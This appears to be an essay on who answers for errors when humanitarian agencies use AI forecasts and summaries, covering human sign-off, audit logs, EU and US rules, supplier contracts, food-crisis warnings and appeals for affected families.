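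Li and colleagues, who criticised the tests of Google's flood model, offer a standard for judging developers. Before anyone uses a model for real warnings, its developer should test it in ways that match that use, check how far the results depend on the testers' choices, and compare it with the best models already in use locally. Independent experts should then review the work. A developer that skipped these steps would share responsibility for what its users did not know. But the developer of a free public forecast has no contract with the agency that uses it, so it may face nothing worse than bad publicity.

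### Does a human decision-maker keep responsibility clear?

Many organisations try to settle who is responsible by having a person make the final decision. In *Beyond the algorithm*, Mahanta and Johnson defend this approach using the experience of Data Friendly Space, the nonprofit where Johnson works. Its GANNET SituationHub collects documents about a crisis from sources that staff have chosen, and a language model summarises them. They argue that when humans make the final decisions, responsibility for harm rests with human judgement. But their own cases show that this does not settle which person is responsible.

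After the March 2025 earthquake in Myanmar, the system took in government propaganda that resembled ordinary crisis reporting. An outside body, the Myanmar Information Management Unit, noticed it during a manual review, and Data Friendly Space's staff then excluded it. The article is unclear about how far the propaganda got. It describes staff keeping the material out of outputs that would inform the response, but also reports that the propaganda had entered the system's output before anyone caught it. Both could be true if it reached only a draft. A record of which documents went into each version, and who received it, would show what happened.

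If an aid official had acted on the propaganda, naming that official as the decision-maker would have explained little about how the error happened. Other people had chosen the sources, designed a system that could not recognise disinformation, and checked its output. Any of them might have been better placed to prevent the error.

The Myanmar system also cited a UNICEF appeal for information that came from a similar document about Cameroon, because of errors in how it had ingested and tagged documents. A reviewer could have found this by opening the source, but not by checking that the citation looked right.

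In the Occupied Palestinian Territories, the system repeatedly merged information about Gaza and the West Bank, which hid how severe conditions were in Gaza and misrepresented needs in the West Bank. An analyst could correct one report by hand, but the next would have had the same fault. Analysts needed the technical team to fix the problem permanently by reconfiguring the system to work by governorate, a smaller administrative area.

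Mahanta and Johnson acknowledge that people who don't understand a system's limits may become "passive validators". Data Friendly Space therefore has analysts and technical staff review outputs together, and it can require closer checks for outputs that affect money or policy. The measures are sensible, but the article is the organisation's account of its own product, and it does not count the errors that reviewers caught or missed, so it cannot show how well the measures work.

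Critics object that a human reviewer may do little except absorb the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that takes the force of a crash. An analyst who must approve 300 summaries in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each. If an error gets through, the analyst who signed off on the summary can be blamed, even though the manager who set the workload had more control over whether errors were caught.

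A reviewer can fairly answer for an output only if they have enough time to check it, enough information to find its errors, and the power to refuse it without being punished. Whoever withholds any of these should answer for doing so. In the flood case, the supplier would have to explain why the analyst never learned of a broken gauge, and the agency's leaders would have to explain why a rule forbade calling the district before deciding.

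Courts have also looked beyond the person who takes the last step. EU data-protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. A German credit-scoring company argued that it only calculated scores, while banks made the decisions. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it.

Human sign-off still has value because it gives people someone to ask and a chance to stop an obvious mistake. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *AI & human-in-the-loop in the humanitarian sector*, a short guide from May 2026, recommends naming a person accountable for the outcome of every AI-informed decision and choosing reviewers with the knowledge and authority to act on what they find. It also says that checking always takes less time than would be lost by acting on a flawed finding. That claim is too strong,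 because holding back a correct flood warning for an hour to check it leaves villagers an hour less to evacuate.

### What an audit log must record

To judge the analyst fairly, an investigator has to reconstruct what the analyst knew on Tuesday, before the river rose. The table shows what a log of that decision could contain.

| Record | Example | What an investigator could learn |
|---|---|---|
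| Model version | Version 2.3, installed on 4 May | Whether a recent update had changed the forecasts |
| Inputs and their times | Rain forecast from 06:00, one gauge silent since Sunday | Whether the model was using old or missing data |
| Output as displayed | 15% chance of a flood, no warning about the gauge | Whether the display hid a known problem |
| Decision rule | Release cash at 20% | Whether someone had changed the trigger |
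| People's actions | Analyst recommends waiting at 09:40, manager agrees at 10:15 | Who decided and how long they had |
| Their reasons | "Below trigger, no reports of high water" | What they considered and what they overlooked |
| Outcome | Villages flood on Saturday | How decisions like this one usually turn out |

People should write down their reasons at the time they decide, because knowing the outcome can change what they remember. They should do this when they follow the model as well as when they override it. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy's guide advises staff to document every override, which helps developers find weaknesses. But the analyst in this example followed the model, so a list of overrides would leave out the decision that mattered.

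Some systems store a hash of each input file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. An investigator can use the hash to confirm that a file is genuine but cannot recover a lost file from it, so the agency must also keep the files. For a language model, the log should contain the instructions, the documents retrieved and the full answer, because the same question can produce a different answer the next day.

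Logs can also make staff more willing to use a system. *A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience* (Lim, 2026) describes a pilot of Climate RADAR with a city's disaster staff. The system combines data on hazards and vulnerable people into a risk index, which a language model turns into advice for residents, volunteers and officials. Officials must approve drastic steps such as sounding citywide sirens, and the system logs their reasons.

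In interviews, staff asked who would be responsible if a recommendation was wrong. In response, the pilot system logged every recommendation with its time, model version and data sources. Lim reports that this increased trust, which averaged 4.4 out of 5 among staff. However, Lim gives no rating from staff who used the same system without logs. The nearest comparison is from 52 study participants, whose trust averaged 3.38 with conventional tools and 4.41 with Climate RADAR. Climate RADAR also gave more specific advice and required less mental effort, so the logs may have contributed little to the difference.

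Even if the logs did raise trust, the rating would not show that this trust matched the system's reliability. A log might reassure staff by protecting them from blame, however often the system was wrong. Lim leaves to future work how staff adjust their reliance over time.

The pilot's evidence on reliability is also flawed because its calibration chart compares the predicted risk with how often people carried out the recommended action, rather than with how often a flood or heatwave occurred. A false alarm could therefore count in the system's favour if everyone followed the recommendation.

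### Binding rules in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires some of these practices for "high-risk" systems. Developers will have to build systems that log events automatically and that a person can override or stop, and they will have to tell users about the systems' accuracy and limits. Organisations that use the systems will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This partly answers the objection about powerless reviewers, because appointing one would break the law.

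Users will have to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. That may be too short for food-crisis forecasts, which can extend nine months ahead. An agency could meet the minimum and still delete the logs before anyone knew whether the forecast was right.

Most of these duties are not yet in force. The EU postponed them in an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the duties for stand-alone systems, including those that control access to essential services, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Duties for AI built into regulated products now start on 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. By October 2026 only one of the requested standards, on quality management, had appeared, according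 to an updated version of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that some transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026. For example, a chatbot that answers refugees' questions must generally make clear that it is an AI. Organisations must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A situation report that an analyst has signed may therefore need no label, although readers cannot tell how long the analyst spent on it.

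Lim's statement that the Act classes disaster-related decision systems as high-risk is too broad. The list in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* includes systems that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, and systems that dispatch emergency services or prioritize calls. It does not name flood forecasts, damage maps or hunger forecasts. A damage map could still come under the rules if its developer intended it to set the order in which ambulances go out.

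Examples from the European Commission help show which benefits systems count as high-risk. A tool that uses anonymised data to suggest suitable services and fill in application forms does not count, nor does one that only recommends which office should assess an application. Software that removes a family from a government's aid list would be much closer to the systems the rules are meant to cover. The European Union confirmed in the amending law that a developer that considers a listed system too harmless to count as high-risk must still document that judgement and register the system.

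### US federal rules, and who falls outside both systems

In April 2025 the White House's budget office issued a memorandum, M-25-21, on US federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI. An AI use is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. The memorandum gave agencies a year to introduce testing before use, impact assessments, monitoring, trained human oversight and, where appropriate, human review and appeals.

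This definition depends more on a decision's effect on people than the EU's list does, so it could cover a flood warning. But much depends on how "principal basis" is interpreted. Forecasters at the National Hurricane Center, a federal body, used Google's model as one source among several, so they could argue that no single AI output was the principal basis for a warning. Agencies can also waive individual requirements, and the memorandum excludes national security systems. A later administration can withdraw the memorandum, because it is an instruction from the executive branch to its own agencies.

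| | EU AI Act | US memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| UN bodies | Legal immunity largely prevents enforcement, even against bodies based in the EU | They are not federal agencies, so it does not bind them |
| Aid groups | A group based in the EU can have duties as a user, but the strictest apply only to high-risk uses | It does not bind them directly, though a federal grant or contract could set similar terms |
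| Companies | It binds those that sell AI systems in the EU, wherever they are based | It affects them through the terms of federal contracts |

Article 2 of the EU AI Act sets the rule for companies (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). It gives little protection to a village in Kenya or Myanmar if the company sells its forecasts only outside the EU. Although the World Food Programme, a UN body, has its headquarters in Rome, an Italian regulator could not simply fine it for keeping poor logs. UN bodies therefore depend mostly on their own policies, voluntary peer review and whatever their donors and contracts require.

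### What agencies can require from suppliers

Contracts matter more where the law does not apply, but an agency can negotiate terms only for AI it knows it is buying. *Reinventing Humanitarian Aid Procurement for the Age of AI* (Coppi, 2026), a report for the digital-rights group Access Now, draws on 70 interviews in the humanitarian, public, academic, private and social sectors. Coppi found that AI often enters aid organisations through updates and add-ons to software they already use. Some of it works in the background where staff never see it, so they cannot take responsibility for output they don't know came from a model.

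Coppi therefore advises agencies to assume that any outside digital system may contain AI, especially if they cannot audit it. Coppi also criticises purchasing that focuses on price and treats software as a fixed product, even though the supplier can change the model after the sale.

An agency could protect itself by requiring these terms:

- notice before the supplier adds or changes a model, with enough time to test the new version
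- access to the old version, so that an investigator can rerun a disputed forecast
- logs in a format that the agency can read without the supplier's help
- prompt warning of any error that the supplier or another customer finds
- a right for outside experts to audit the system and share their findings with affected people
- the return of the agency's data and records when the contract ends

Large suppliers have little reason to offer these terms to a small charity, particularly one on a free licence. Coppi thinks organisations can best reduce risk by developing their own systems with open-source software and trusted outside providers, but acknowledges that most cannot afford this in the short to medium term. Several charities could negotiate one contract together. The UN's International Computing Centre already offers UN agencies hosting and a place to test AI safely, and donors could fund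 a similar service for local groups.

Access Now campaigns for digital rights, and Coppi's interviews do not show how often AI arrives unnoticed. But an agency can easily check the finding by asking each current supplier which features use AI, what those features do and when they last changed.

### Proposals for food-crisis warnings

Specialists in hunger forecasting make more detailed proposals in *Responsible use of artificial intelligence and machine learning for food security* (Anderson, Becker-Reshef and colleagues, 2026). They recommend using AI selectively, with expert oversight and transparent methods, and using it for monitoring and forecasting where data are plentiful. According to the abstract, part of which is reproduced by the Living Library, cuts in aid have put early-warning systems under great pressure to save money with AI. If agencies used it to replace analysts in countries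 with poor data, they would lose the people best able to notice and explain a bad forecast.

Two of the researchers' institutions describe how this could work. According to WorldPop, the team wants independent auditors to accredit each version of a model and wants someone to review every forecast AI produces. The University of Maryland's *AI can help predict food crises* gives the example of using AI to search decades of old reports for situations like the present one, while analysts remain accountable for the final assessment. Accreditation would be stronger than the UN's voluntary peer review if agencies agreed to use only accredited models. Someone would have to pay the auditors, and they would need to reassess each update in time for the next hunger season.

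FEWS NET, a famine early-warning network, is also trying to make its analysts' reasoning easier to check. *AI can boost, not replace, early warning systems that predict hunger crises* (Button, 2026) describes plans for causal graphs, which map how one factor affects another, and a structured database of assumptions. Suppose an analyst forecasts enough food in March, assuming that the rains begin by October and a border stays open. If hunger rises anyway, a reviewer could look up both assumptions and see which failed. Button is FEWS NET's communications lead, so the article is better evidence of the network's intentions than of results.

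Causal evidence also matters when officials justify how they responded to a forecast. Machefer and colleagues compared the inputs their models relied on with estimates of what makes a crisis more likely. The local level of food prices was the most important input, but an unusually high level had no detectable effect on the chance of a crisis three months later. Conflict events contributed little to the forecasts, yet a month with unusually many of them raised the chance of a crisis by 1.7 or 4.9 percentage points, depending on the database. A minister who defended price subsidies by saying that food prices were the model's most important input would therefore be giving a poor justification. The causal estimates are also uncertain, because unmeasured factors could explain some of the effects.

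Analysts for the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), which rates hunger in many countries, weigh several kinds of evidence and agree on a rating together, so there may be no single person who made the decision. Roelvink, Liem and Comes spent a year studying how models could support this work. *Responsibly developing data-driven models for humanitarian decision-making* (2025) reports clear mismatches between what the work needed and both the usual ways of building models and existing frameworks for responsible AI. A record of an IPC decision would at least have to show which evidence the group accepted, what part a model played and who disagreed.

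### Explanations and appeals for affected people

A person who loses aid because of a score deserves to know that the score existed, what part it played and how to challenge it. Under the EU's AI Act, someone significantly affected by a decision that used a high-risk system has a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right will not help most people who receive humanitarian aid, because of where they live. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy's guide recommends giving them ways to report errors, ask questions and contest decisions, but its advice is not binding.

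A useful explanation has to cover how the model's target was defined as well as which inputs it used. Mussgnug (2025), in *Technology as uncharted territory*, points out that experts who measure poverty are expected to justify their definition of it and state its limits, while developers of AI poverty predictions often do neither. Suppose a family has lost its income but still has a house, and a model ranks it as less poor because the training data measured poverty by possessions. Learning that "roof type" lowered the score would not tell the family what to contest. The family's complaint is about the definition of poverty, and an appeal officer who could correct only factual errors would have to reject it.

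Appeals also have to be quick. If an agency distributes food monthly and takes six weeks to decide an appeal, a family it wrongly excluded will miss at least one distribution. The agency could provide food until it decides, though it would then feed some families who turn out not to qualify. It should also review a random sample of exclusions, because people who cannot read the notice, or who fear the local official, may never complain.

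The villagers in the flood example need a different remedy, because nobody made a decision about them individually and no appeal could get them the cash before the flood. They could reasonably demand a public investigation, a chance to question the agency, and money for recovery. They could also ask for a say in whether the trigger stays at 20%.

### The costs of disclosure

The records that make an investigation possible can also expose the people they describe. A log of aid decisions may contain names, locations and the reason a family qualified, such as sexual violence. WorldPop reports that Anderson's team recommends using only aggregated data or data without identifying details. But in a hamlet of three households, a count of "one survivor receiving support" could still identify that person. Agencies should keep such records away from the public and limit which staff can open them.

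In a war, someone who logs that they rejected a government's report as propaganda may face arrest if the government sees the log. Mahanta and Johnson describe a policy of not naming specific organisations in the Palestinian deployment, to protect staff and keep access to people in need. They acknowledge that this makes the reports less accurate. An agency could record each omission and the reason for it in a restricted log, so that a later reviewer does not mistake the omission for a model error.

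Companies might refuse disclosure to protect trade secrets. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company making this argument about an automated credit assessment must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. Aid agencies could write a similar arrangement into their contracts, with an independent auditor in place of the court.

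The risk of gaming depends on what the model measures. If families learn that owning a motorcycle lowers their score, some will hide theirs, and those who answer honestly may lose their place. A trader who knew that high food prices would release aid might report false prices. Knowing a flood trigger does not let anyone raise the river, so an agency has little reason to keep that trigger secret. For household scores, the agency could publish the kinds of information it uses and how often the scores are wrong, show the exact weights only to auditors, and still tell each family which facts decided its result.
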